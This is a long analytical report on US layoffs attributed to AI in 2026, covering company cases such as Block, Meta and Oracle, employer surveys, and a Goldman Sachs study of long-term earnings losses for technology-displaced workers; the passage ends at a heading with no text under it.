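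The November jobs report was weaker. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau also cut its figure for new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.3% in March. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. It quoted one economist who called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that payrolls could hardly grow when most people who wanted a job had one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) said the job losses suggested that high interest rates and inflation were making employers hire less. The official layoff count for November,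 when AI-attributed cuts jumped again, is not out yet.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' layoff figures for March, when published, will not show why people lost their jobs. The Bureau asks employers how many people they laid off but not why, and it breaks the answers down by industry, region and size of workplace but not by occupation. The figures therefore cannot distinguish bank clerks whose work was taken over by an AI system from mortgage staff laid off because they had too few customers. In its separate survey of displaced workers, the Bureau does ask for a reason, but technology is not among the three options.

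## Company statements and employer surveys: was AI the cause of the cuts?

Official layoff figures don't include reasons, so the evidence on whether AI caused job cuts comes mostly from employers. Of the companies other than Dell that journalists repeatedly cited in spring 2026, only Block gave as its main explanation that AI let fewer people do the work. Atlassian and Meta were cutting jobs largely to pay for AI, Oracle gave several reasons, and Amazon didn't blame AI. In surveys, few employers report laying anyone off because of AI, though the share rose in 2026.

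### What "because of AI" can mean

An insurer that cuts 40 jobs and cites AI may have replaced 40 clerks with software that processes claims. It may have closed a marketing team to pay for computing power, although no software has taken over the marketing. Or it may be citing AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting it hired 40 people too many in 2021.

The clerks probably face the worst prospects. If software can process claims at one insurer, other insurers will buy it too, and the clerks may have to change occupation. Other employers may still want the marketing staff. So the history of people whose occupations shrank because of technology is a better guide to the clerks' future than to the marketing staff's.

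Andy Challenger's comments on the March figures were mostly about money moving from jobs to AI. In the release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, he said that in industries other than technology, AI "can't replace jobs completely" but "is costing jobs". By his account, then, not all of the 15,341 cuts attributed to AI were cases of AI taking over a person's work.

### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its head, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a "significantly smaller team" using the AI tools Block was building could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

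Block attached Dorsey's letter to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US stock market regulator. In the notice itself, Block gave a blander purpose for the cuts, to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI only when listing risks, saying the tools might not bring the benefits it expected.

Block's gross profit rose 17% in 2025, to $10.36 billion. But its share price had lagged, and it had been restructuring since 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Some of the cuts would probably have happened without AI. Early in February, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews.

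Block had also hired very fast during the pandemic. The Decoder pointed out that its workforce grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, and that Block capped the number at 12,000 in November 2023. Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired, which he attributed to building separate organisations for Square and Cash App. But he said he had dealt with the problem two years earlier, Fortune (2026) reported.

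Block's headcounts don't settle whether AI or overhiring caused the cut. Even with 6,000 people, the company would have about 50% more staff than in 2019, so overhiring is large enough to account for the whole cut. But it doesn't explain the timing very well, since a company that only wanted to undo its pandemic hiring could have done so long before 2026. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told Fortune (2026) that the decision resulted from a "two-year journey" to build AI into the company. Her statement fits Dorsey's account, but it also fits a restructuring that began before the AI tools were much good.

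Dorsey's target of more than $2 million in gross profit per person, against $500,000 from 2019 to 2024, is also a weak test. Dividing Block's 2025 gross profit by 6,000 people already gives about $1.7 million, so the company could get most of the way to the target by cutting staff alone. The harder test is whether Block can keep growing and keep its products working with so few people.

Rehiring would be one sign that AI can't do the work of the people laid off. Block took back about four people within weeks, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said their layoff was a clerical error. Four rehires out of more than 4,000 layoffs are too few to suggest that the AI tools had failed.

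### Atlassian and Meta

Atlassian, an Australian software company, announced on 11 March that it would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes told staff in a message that the purpose was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen the company's finances (Atlassian, 2026). Few companies are likely to provide a clearer case of moving money from wages to AI.

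Cannon-Brookes also wrote that replacing people with AI was not Atlassian's approach, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI made no difference to how many people some areas needed. So AI was probably replacing some workers too. Not long before, he had argued that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years' time, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*.

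AI may have led to job cuts at Atlassian in another way. The company's shares had lost more than half their value since January in a sell-off driven by fears that AI agents would make ordinary business software obsolete, even though its cloud revenue was still growing by more than 25% a year. If Atlassian made the cuts because its share price fell, then investors' expectations about AI contributed to them, whether or not AI could do the work of anyone at the company.

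Meta began cutting hundreds of jobs on 25 March in sales, recruiting, its virtual-reality division Reality Labs and other departments, according to The Next Web's *Meta cuts hundreds more jobs across Reality Labs, recruiting, and sales* (2026). OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) later reported a round of about 700 layoffs, possibly the same one, which Meta called "right-sizing" its investment in Reality Labs.

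Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked the Reality Labs layoffs to Meta's turn towards AI, but the division had been losing so much money that Meta had good reason to shrink it even without AI. In the third quarter of 2025 it had an operating loss of $4.4 billion on revenue of $470 million, TechInformed reported. Meta could put the money into AI instead, and it planned to spend up to $135 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, almost double the previous year's amount.

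The larger cut came on 23 April, when Meta told staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of the company. Meta wanted to become more efficient and offset its spending on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) presented the cuts as a way to protect profit margins and reassure investors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told analysts in January that a single very talented person could now do projects that used to need big teams. That may be true of some work at Meta, but cutting jobs would save the company money even if it were not.

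### Oracle

Press reports in March put Oracle's layoffs at between 10,000 and 30,000. In June, the company reported that it had 141,000 employees on 31 May, down from 162,000 a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*.

Like Dell's 11,000, Oracle's fall of 21,000 employees is a worldwide net figure, so it neither confirms nor rules out the reports of 30,000 layoffs. Oracle did not say how many of the jobs were American. It spent $1.84 billion on severance and other restructuring costs over the year, up from $374 million, according to GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption*, so a great many of the departures must have been layoffs.

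In its *Annual Report* (2026), Oracle told investors that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted" in reductions to its workforce and might lead to more. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) called this "the most candid admission yet" that AI was replacing jobs at scale. Oracle was acknowledging past cuts, but it didn't say how many were due to AI. In the same passage, it listed acquisitions, poor performance, and changes in management, products and strategy as other reasons for adjusting its workforce.

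Oracle also badly needed cash. It spent $55.7 billion on data centres during the year, and its total spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion. It was borrowing heavily to change from a seller of software licences into a provider of cloud computing. Fortune (2026) reported that by early March Oracle had disclosed a restructuring plan that would cost up to $1.6 billion, mostly in severance. AI probably did replace some of the workers Oracle cut, but the company's spending on AI seems a likelier explanation for the size of its AI-related cuts.

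### Amazon

Amazon's message to staff about its largest recent cuts did not mention AI, although critics have accused the company of using AI as an excuse for layoffs. On 28 January 2026 it announced that it would eliminate about 16,000 roles, on top of 14,000 in October 2025. In the message, published by Amazon (2026), its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote that the company was reducing layers of management and removing bureaucracy.

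Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said more directly that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. He blamed the layers that had built up while the company was growing fast. This is plausible, because Amazon's workforce doubled in the pandemic. The company was not short of money either. Its profits rose nearly 40% to about $21 billion in its most recent quarter before the January announcement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

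Even so, *AI Is Slashing 16,000 Jobs a Month in the US* (Curry, 2026) listed Amazon among companies that had used AI efficiencies to justify layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed only 7,624 job cuts to AI in January, so it cannot have attributed all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts that month to AI.

Even so, Jassy may have understated AI's role in the cuts. DW noted that in the summer of 2025 he had said AI would lead to fewer corporate jobs at Amazon. A company that expects to need fewer office staff has a reason to cut management layers now, even if AI can't yet do the managers' work.

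### What employers report in surveys

The five companies are all large and in or close to the technology industry, so they may not be typical. Surveys cover a much wider range of employers, and respondents have less reason to impress investors because their answers are usually anonymous.

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs published an early survey of more than 100 of its own investment bankers, rather than of employers. The bankers reported that 11% of their clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*. The share was 31% among technology, media and communications companies. Nearly half of the bankers said that clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, while only a fifth said mainly to cut costs. Bankers know their clients well, but they may have repeated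 what those clients were telling investors.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University surveyed companies' finance chiefs. They collected 603 responses from their regular panel in November and December 2025, and another 145 from other financial executives by mid-January, the Atlanta Fed (2026) reported. Of those surveyed, 44% said they planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The planned cuts were small, however, and would come to 0.4% of jobs across the economy, or about 502,000, according to Fortune (2026).

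Fortune compared this figure of 502,000 jobs with the roughly 55,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and called it a ninefold increase. The two figures aren't comparable, because the larger one includes plans that companies would disclose only in a confidential survey, while the smaller one covers only public announcements. It is better to compare the 502,000 with all layoffs. Spread over a year, they come to about 42,000 a month, equal to 2% of the number of people employers laid off in March. The finance chiefs also ranked lower costs among the least important reasons for investing in AI, CFO Dive reported.

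The newest evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has surveyed businesses in its region about AI for three consecutive years. In its latest survey, published on 1 September 2026 as *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers reported using AI, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier.

Of the service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, which included May's record AI-attributed cuts, while no manufacturer had. About 13% of those service firms had hired more people because of AI, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*.

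The headline on that article is hard to reconcile with the survey. The New York Fed (2025) reported that the share of AI-using service firms with layoffs because of AI was 10% in 2024 and 1% in 2025. It then rose to 4% in 2026. Many more firms were using AI by then, and the share of all service firms that had laid people off because of AI rose from about 0.4% to 2.4%. These are small numbers from one region, and a handful of firms could account for much of the change, but they give no reason to think that AI layoffs had ended.

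The New York Fed (2026) found that retraining was still the most common response to AI, and that some firms had scaled back hiring while others had added workers to help them use the technology. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* described a survey from St. Louis with similar results. About half of those who answered its staffing question expected no noticeable effect within twelve months, and nearly 20% expected to need slightly fewer people.

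Other surveys have produced much higher figures. Allwork.Space's *1 in 3 Companies Have Already Cut Jobs Thanks to AI* (2026) reports that nearly one in three companies surveyed by the magazine Chief Executive said they had already reduced headcount because of AI. But reduced headcount can include attrition as well as layoffs, and the New York Fed asked about only six months. In the Chief Executive survey, 53% of companies planned to expand their workforce in 2026.

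All these percentages are shares of firms, so they can be low even when AI layoffs are widely reported. A survey that counts each firm once gives Meta the same weight as a dental practice. If a few very large companies make most of the AI-related cuts, 96% of the firms that use AI can truthfully report none.

### Do employers exaggerate AI's part, or understate it?

Many people who follow the technology industry think companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. This is usually called "AI washing", a term Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has used for falsely linking unrelated layoffs to AI, according to The American Bazaar. Altman would rather people didn't blame his products for unemployment, but he also profits when companies believe AI can do their employees' work, so it's hard to say whether the criticism serves his interests. The technology writer Om Malik (2026) was harsher, accusing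 Block, Amazon, Google and Meta of using AI as cover for reckless hiring during the pandemic.

Companies have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI, because doing so can please investors. Curry wrote that Atlassian's shares rose after the company described its layoffs as an investment in AI, and Andy Challenger has also said that naming AI can win over investors. Curry cited the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which also suspects technology companies of presenting layoffs as good news for the stock market. Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster than it was.

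That argument is evidence against mass replacement, but it can't rule out replacement on the scale that employers report. If companies produced the same output without the 502,000 jobs that finance chiefs expected to cut, output per worker would rise by only about 0.4%. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for many reasons.

Evidence of overhiring has a similar weakness. It shows that a company had another reason to cut jobs, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A manager may know for years that a department is too big and cut it only when AI makes a smaller staff seem safe. Both explanations would then be true, and the jobs might have lasted considerably longer without AI.

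Employers may also understate AI's effect, because they mention the people they lay off but not the people they never hire. In April, for example, Meta announced that it would lay off 8,000 people and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. The unfilled roles made up more than two-fifths of the reduction, but no count of layoffs will include them. An accounting firm in the St. Louis survey said that AI had raised its capacity by 30% to 40%, so it needed fewer new staff than it had planned.

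Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker reviewed what nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, told investors about the third quarter of 2025. Only a little over 15% of the layoffs they discussed had to do with AI. But *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply than others.

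This is suggestive, but AI may not be why these companies cut job openings. Many may have been technology companies still recovering from overhiring. Companies that talked a lot about tariffs had also cut openings disproportionately, and Walker found no relationship between AI exposure and jobs in the economy as a whole.

Some employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in job cuts. Employees, unions and patients generally don't like to hear about AI, though investors may. The hospital system Montefiore, for example, rejected its nurses' claim that it was replacing them with AI.

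Employers could easily be overstating AI's role in the layoffs they announce while saying nothing about the vacancies they closed because of it. The count of AI-attributed cuts would then be higher than the number of people software has replaced, but still lower than the total number of jobs lost to AI, including those vacancies.

### Attempts to get better records

New York State requires large employers to notify it before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notification form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. Hardly any employers ticked it in the first year.

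Employers' answers about automation on layoff notices may be less informative than they look. Some employers may leave the box blank when they should tick it, because ticking it invites bad publicity. But many can truthfully leave it blank. A company that lays people off to pay for data centres or to remove layers of management has not automated their jobs. Small employers don't have to file a notice at all.

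US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report their AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would also have to report jobs they had left unfilled because of AI, which would cover cases like Meta's 6,000 vacancies, but they would decide for themselves which jobs those were. Congress had not passed the bill when the March figures came out, so employers could still choose whether to cite AI.

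## Forty years of worker histories: the Goldman Sachs displacement study

Mei and Rindels studied people who lost jobs in occupations that earlier technologies were shrinking. Ten years later, these workers' earnings had grown nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced. The gap with people displaced from other occupations was about half as large. This is fairly good evidence that losing a job in a shrinking occupation is worse than losing one elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how much worse, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

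The public knows the note mainly through journalists' quotations and paraphrases. Their accounts agree on the main results but include no margins of error and very little about the statistical method. Where the paraphrases differ, direct quotations from Mei and Rindels are the safest guide.

### How the study worked

Mei and Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews the same people repeatedly over much of their lives. Lichtenberg reported in April that they followed more than 20,000 people in two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. Two of the Bureau's youth surveys fit this description. One began in 1979 with 12,686 people born from 1957 to 1964, and the other in 1997 with 8,984 people born from 1980 to 1984.

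Interviewers ask what work people do, what it pays, and when and why each job ended. Economists can therefore compare a worker's earnings before a job loss with their earnings many years later. The Bureau's survey of displaced workers includes far more people but covers only jobs lost in the previous three years, so it can't show whether workers' earnings have recovered after ten years.

Second, Mei and Rindels picked the technology-disrupted occupations separately for each decade since 1980. A typist who lost her job in 1985 and a travel agent who lost his in 2003 could therefore both count as technology-displaced, even if travel agencies were still growing in 1985.

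The press accounts don't include the list of occupations, but a later list gives an idea of what might be on it. In *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, the financial journalist 赵 listed 25 occupations that Goldman Sachs used in a separate report on 22 October 2026 as the clearest past cases of technology reducing the need for workers. They include typists, file clerks, telephone operators, proofreaders, meter readers, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the new technology arrived. It fell most among photo processors, by nearly 60%, as digital cameras spread.

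Finally, Mei and Rindels compared the technology-displaced workers with people who were never displaced, which shows the total harm from losing a job in a shrinking occupation. They also compared them with workers displaced from more stable occupations. Both of these groups had lost jobs, so this comparison shows only the additional harm from having been in a shrinking occupation.

The full sample is 20,000 people, most of whom probably never lost a job in a technology-disrupted occupation. Journalists did not report how many did. If, say, 8,000 had been displaced at some point, a tenth of them from such occupations, the main results would depend on 800 people. Splitting the 800 by age, education or the state of the economy would leave a few hundred in each group, and averages for groups that small can easily be inaccurate.

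### What happened after the job loss

The table gives the main results as Lichtenberg, Sor and Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) reported them.

| Outcome for technology-displaced workers | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new job | About one month longer | Other displaced workers |
| Real earnings in the new job | Loss of more than 3% | Other displaced workers, whose losses were negligible |
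| Real earnings growth over ten years | Nearly 10 percentage points lower | Never-displaced workers |
| Real earnings growth over ten years | 5 percentage points lower | Other displaced workers |
| Marriage | Less likely at any given age | Never-displaced workers |

In the ten-year figures, technology-displaced workers were nearly 10 points behind never-displaced workers and 5 points behind other displaced workers. The other displaced workers were therefore nearly 5 points behind the never-displaced. Roughly half of the 10-point gap is thus associated with losing a job of any kind, and the rest is specific to technology-disrupted occupations.

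Most of the shortfall also seems to develop after people return to work. Technology-displaced workers lost a little over 3% when they started their new jobs, about a third of the eventual gap with the never-displaced. Other displaced workers lost almost nothing at first but also fell behind over the decade. Smaller pay rises or further job losses could explain this. Sor reported that, for ten years, technology-displaced workers faced a higher risk of becoming unemployed again.

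The press accounts do not make clear whether "earnings" means pay for the year or pay per hour worked. If it means pay for the year, the 10-point gap already includes wages lost in later months without work, so adding those losses separately would count them twice.

Other displaced workers lost surprisingly little at first, given that academic studies of long-tenured workers have often found large losses. The most likely reason is that the Goldman Sachs sample includes many people who lost a job when they were young and had held it only briefly, so they had little seniority to lose.

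Mei and Rindels also found that people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age. These findings made vivid headlines, but journalists gave no figures for them. For marriage, Mei and Rindels compared them with people who had never been displaced, so losing a job in any occupation might have had much the same effect.

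The unemployment rate can recover quickly even when individual workers suffer lasting losses, so a recovery doesn't answer Mei and Rindels' findings. In August 2025 Goldman Sachs published a forecast by Briggs and his colleague Dong, who found that technological change had historically stopped having a noticeable effect on unemployment after two years. A typist who finds work as a cashier after five months no longer counts as unemployed, but she may earn less for the rest of her career.

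### Three workers who start at $60,000

Suppose three workers each earn $60,000. One is never displaced, one loses a job in a stable occupation and one loses a job in a technology-disrupted occupation. Journalists reported the gaps between the groups but not how fast anyone's pay grew, so the table uses two assumed growth rates for the never-displaced worker's real earnings, 20% and 5% over ten years. It rounds the gaps to 10 and 5 percentage points.

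| Real earnings | Never displaced | Displaced from a stable occupation | Technology-displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job loss | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| In the first new job | – | about $60,000 | about $58,200 |
| After ten years, assuming 20% growth for the never-displaced | $72,000 | $69,000 | $66,000 |
| After ten years, assuming 5% growth for the never-displaced | $63,000 | $60,000 | $57,000 |

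With 20% growth, the technology-displaced worker earns $6,000 a year less than a worker who was never displaced and $3,000 less than one displaced from a stable occupation, but still 10% more than before she lost her job. With 5% growth, the dollar gaps are the same, but she earns $3,000 less than she did ten years earlier. The study's main result is consistent with both cases.

If the earnings gap grew in equal steps, from $600 in the first year to $6,000 in the tenth, the technology-displaced worker would earn $33,000 less over the decade than the never-displaced one. That is a little over half a year's starting pay. The true total would probably be higher, because part of the gap appears as soon as she takes the new job.

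### Occupational downgrading

Mei and Rindels attribute much of the damage to occupational downgrading. Technology-displaced workers were more likely than other displaced workers to move into routine occupations that need fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. Yahoo Finance quoted Mei as writing that this is likely because the technology that eliminated the workers' jobs also "eroded the value of their existing skills".

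This could happen to a typist, whose employer pays her to type quickly and accurately. Once managers have word processors and write their own letters, her skill is worth less to every employer. She may search for weeks before accepting that few typing jobs are left. She then becomes a cashier, where her experience earns her nothing extra and pay rises are small. Self-service tills may later threaten that job too, and cashiers are on the list of 25 occupations that 赵 published.

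This explanation would account for a longer search, a lower starting wage, slow wage growth afterwards and a higher risk of losing the next job. It also implies that people who have spent less time in an occupation should suffer less, because they have less to unlearn. In the data, workers who had held the lost job for a shorter time did do better, "likely because their skills were less occupation-specific", Mei wrote in the October note that Lichtenberg covered.

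But the same pattern could have other causes. Long-serving workers often earn more because of seniority, which they lose when the job ends even if their skills are in demand. Some workers in shrinking occupations may also have started with weaker analytical skills, and would have ended up in routine work even if their occupation had not shrunk. When an occupation shrinks, many people with the same experience look for work at once, so some will settle for a worse job.

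Comparing typists with other displaced office workers who had the same schooling, seniority and test scores could help separate these explanations. Most participants in each youth survey took an aptitude test, so this is possible. If the typists still moved into more routine work, the case for skills losing their value would be much stronger. The press accounts don't mention such a comparison.

### Recessions

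Losing a job to technology was considerably worse in a recession. The gap in unemployment between technology-displaced and other displaced workers widened by about three weeks, according to Lichtenberg. The gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force widened by five percentage points each. If the usual gap in search time is a month, technology-displaced workers in a recession took about seven weeks longer than other displaced workers to find a job.

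These differences are between two groups who both lost jobs in a bad economy, so they leave out the harm a recession does to everyone looking for work. The total harm to a technology-displaced worker would be larger.

Firms are also more likely to cut routine jobs during downturns, when they are under the most pressure to save money. Briggs found the same in an October study of past automation, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. 赵 reported that employment in the sample of 25 occupations fell by about a further 4% for each extra percentage point on the national unemployment rate. So the workers most likely to lose a job to technology are also fairly likely to lose it at the worst time, during a downturn.

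The United States was not in a recession in March 2026, so the larger losses associated with recessions wouldn't necessarily apply to people laid off that month. But unemployed people were finding work much more slowly than three years earlier. People laid off in spring 2026 may have faced some of the same difficulty if recessions harm technology-displaced workers mainly because there are few openings, but may not have if the harm comes from the kind of workers firms let go in recessions.

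### Who recovered better

Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and more often moved into analytical work that new technology made more productive. Mei and Rindels presented this as a reason to doubt that AI would be especially harmful to new graduates.

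The 10-point gap is an average, so a smaller loss for some groups means a larger one for others. If half of the technology-displaced workers were in the better-off group, that group would be about 6.7 points behind the never-displaced and the rest about 13.3 points behind. In the example with 20% growth, a worker in the better-off group would end up earning $68,000 and one in the other group $64,000. Journalists do not make clear whether workers needed all three advantages or only one to halve their losses. The three also overlap, since young people are more likely than older people to have degrees, and graduates often move to cities.

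Older workers may have a harder time than younger ones, but the study provides little evidence about people close to retirement. If Mei and Rindels used the two youth surveys, the oldest people in the sample turned 69 in 2026, so nobody who lost a job after the age of 59 could have been followed for ten years. The oldest people in the later cohort turned 46 that year, so the ten-year results for people displaced in their forties and fifties must come entirely from the cohort born between 1957 and 1964.

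The finding about young workers also seems to conflict with other research from the same bank. Fortune (2026) reported Peng's estimate that AI was harming entry-level workers the most. Both could be right, because a laid-off 23-year-old programmer may recover faster than a 50-year-old even if fewer 23-year-old programmers are being hired. Mei and Rindels' comparison of displaced workers would not include the harm to those who never get hired.

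Workers who took a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing a job also did better. Their real wages grew about two percentage points more over the following decade, and they were ten percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. According to Wallace, Mei and Rindels wrote that retrained workers tended to move into jobs with "higher abstract content" and that this made them less exposed to future automation.

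Two points is a small gain. In the example with 20% growth, it would raise the technology-displaced worker's pay after ten years from $66,000 to $67,200. A worker who delayed returning to work by two months to finish a course would give up about $10,000 and, at $1,200 a year, need more than eight years to earn it back. The lower risk of unemployment may be the better reason to retrain.

It is also hard to tell how much of either benefit comes from the training. People who retrain may be more determined than others, or have savings or a working spouse to support them, and might have found steadier jobs anyway, which would make the programmes look better than they are. But people who quickly find a good job have no need to retrain, so those who do may have the poorest prospects, which would make the programmes look worse. The study shows that retraining and steadier work went together, but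 a government deciding whether to pay for courses would need better evidence, ideally from a trial that offered places by lottery.

### Would these workers have fallen behind anyway?

Workers don't enter occupations at random, so job loss may not explain all of the gap between technology-displaced workers and others. A typist in 1985 probably had less schooling than the average worker, and her pay might have risen more slowly even if she had kept her job.

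Pay can also stagnate for people who keep their jobs in a shrinking occupation. In a hypothetical example, real pay grows over ten years by 13% for data-entry clerks who keep their jobs, 10% for clerks who lose them, and an average of 20% for never-displaced workers in all occupations. The displaced clerks' pay growth is 10 points below that average, but only three of those points are due to losing their jobs, and the other seven are due to their occupation. Mei and Rindels may well have adjusted for such differences, as economists usually do, but the press accounts don't mention what they adjusted for.

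Workers who were never displaced are an unusually fortunate comparison group. Someone who was never displaced in decades of interviews has probably had a very stable career, with a reliable employer and perhaps better health. An ordinary worker who keeps a job this year may still lose one five years from now. Workers displaced by technology would probably be less than 10 points behind such ordinary workers. This is a good reason to give more weight to the 5-point gap with other displaced workers, who had also lost a job at least once.

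People leave shrinking occupations at different times, which could also bias the results. A travel agent who saw online booking coming and moved into hotel management in 1998 would not count as displaced. Those who stayed until their agency closed may have had the fewest alternatives, which would partly explain their later difficulties.

Technology can also harm people who keep their jobs, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, reported that American workers' chances of moving into better-paid occupations had fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. A welder who is never laid off may still miss out on promotion because the better-paid job no longer exists. If technology held back the earnings of never-displaced workers in this way, the 10-point gap would understate its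 harm.

These biases don't cancel out neatly, and their combined size can't be calculated from the published figures. The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because technology-displaced workers did worse than both comparison groups on nearly every measure, but the exact figures of 10 and 5 points are much less certain.

### How to tell that technology shrank an occupation

Employment records show that an occupation is shrinking but not why. Digital cameras are the obvious reason photo processing jobs declined, but the cause is less clear in other occupations. Harvard economists Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) reported that retail sales employment had fallen by 25% in a decade, "likely because of technological improvements in online retail". The word "likely" is appropriate because shop assistants can also lose their jobs because of rising rents or a new competitor.

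Imports and offshoring are harder to separate from technology. A typesetter might lose work to desktop publishing software, or to a cheaper printer abroad who can take the job only because files now travel over the internet. If Mei and Rindels' list includes occupations that shrank mainly because of foreign competition, their results partly measure the harm from trade. The typesetter's skills lose their value either way, but the distinction matters for predictions about AI, which may affect different places and industries from those that imports hit.

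Mei and Rindels also chose occupations in hindsight, selecting those in which employment had already fallen steeply. They therefore left out occupations that adopted new technology and kept growing, or shrank only slightly. Spreadsheets, for example, took over much of accountants' arithmetic, but accounting remained a large profession. The study covers what happened to workers when technology shrank their occupation, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

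Researchers select AI-exposed occupations, by contrast, before anyone knows whether employment in them will fall. Some will probably shrink as typing did, and others may grow. Applying the 10-point gap to everyone in an AI-exposed occupation would assume that all of these occupations will shrink.

### Typists then, programmers now

AI threatens some of the same occupations that earlier technologies shrank. Telephone operators, claims clerks and bill collectors are among those most at risk of being replaced by AI, according to the April 2026 version of Peng's research published by Goldman Sachs. Telephone operators and bill collectors were also among the 25 occupations in the bank's October report. The past is probably a reasonable guide for these workers, because many do routine office work, and if AI takes it over they will be looking for jobs with much the same skills as the clerks of the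 1990s had.

The comparison is weaker for programmers, accountants and legal assistants, whom Goldman Sachs identified in 2025 as also at higher risk. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs said AI was already affecting consultants and graphic designers too. Many of these people are college graduates in cities, so on the historical evidence they should lose about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. They may also have more savings and more contacts who can help them find work.

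They could plausibly do worse, however. In the past, workers recovered by moving up into jobs that needed more analysis, where computers helped them instead of competing with them. A clerk could train as a programmer, for example. AI systems can now write code, analyse data and draft legal documents, so the number of these jobs may be shrinking. A degree would then protect workers less than it did. Retraining might also help less than Mei and Rindels found, because their results depend on the analytical jobs that were available after earlier waves of technology.

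New jobs may also need different skills. Building data centres and power plants for AI creates work, but Goldman Sachs noted that displaced knowledge workers may not be suited to the jobs in demand. A graphic designer could retrain as an electrician, but this would take years and she might well earn less at first. The study's results for people who took vocational programmes are perhaps more relevant to her than its results for college graduates.

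Earlier technologies may also have reduced employment differently from AI. According to 赵, employment in 17 of the 25 occupations in Goldman's October report fell mainly because more people left or lost their jobs, and less because employers hired fewer people. If AI reduces employment mainly by leading employers to leave vacancies unfilled, as some evidence from 2026 suggests, fewer people will be displaced and more will never get into the occupation. The Goldman Sachs study would then describe a smaller share of the people AI harms.

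Public policy could change the outcome as well. The Futurism journalist Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI*, objected that the word "scarring" makes the harm seem natural, though measures such as mandatory severance pay and job placement could reduce it. The objection is fair, because Mei and Rindels measured what happened to Americans with the benefits and training available at the time. Workers with more support might have had smaller losses, and the same study in another country could have had quite different results.

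The study identifies no one as having lost a job to generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. The ten-year results cannot include such workers, because anyone followed for ten years by April 2026 must have lost a job by April 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mei's October follow-up covers people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025, but none of them will reach the ten-year mark before 2035.

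## Other studies of displaced workers, including those laid off since 2025

Economists outside Goldman Sachs have also found that people who lose their jobs can earn less for many years, partly because their skills are outdated. Estimates of the loss range from 2% to 25%, mainly because the economists studied very different groups of workers. Mei and Rindels' results fall within that range.

There is much less evidence on people laid off since 2025. Those who lost AI-exposed jobs have taken longer to find work than other displaced workers, but AI may not have caused their layoffs, and nobody can yet know what they will earn in ten years.

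### How much displaced workers lose

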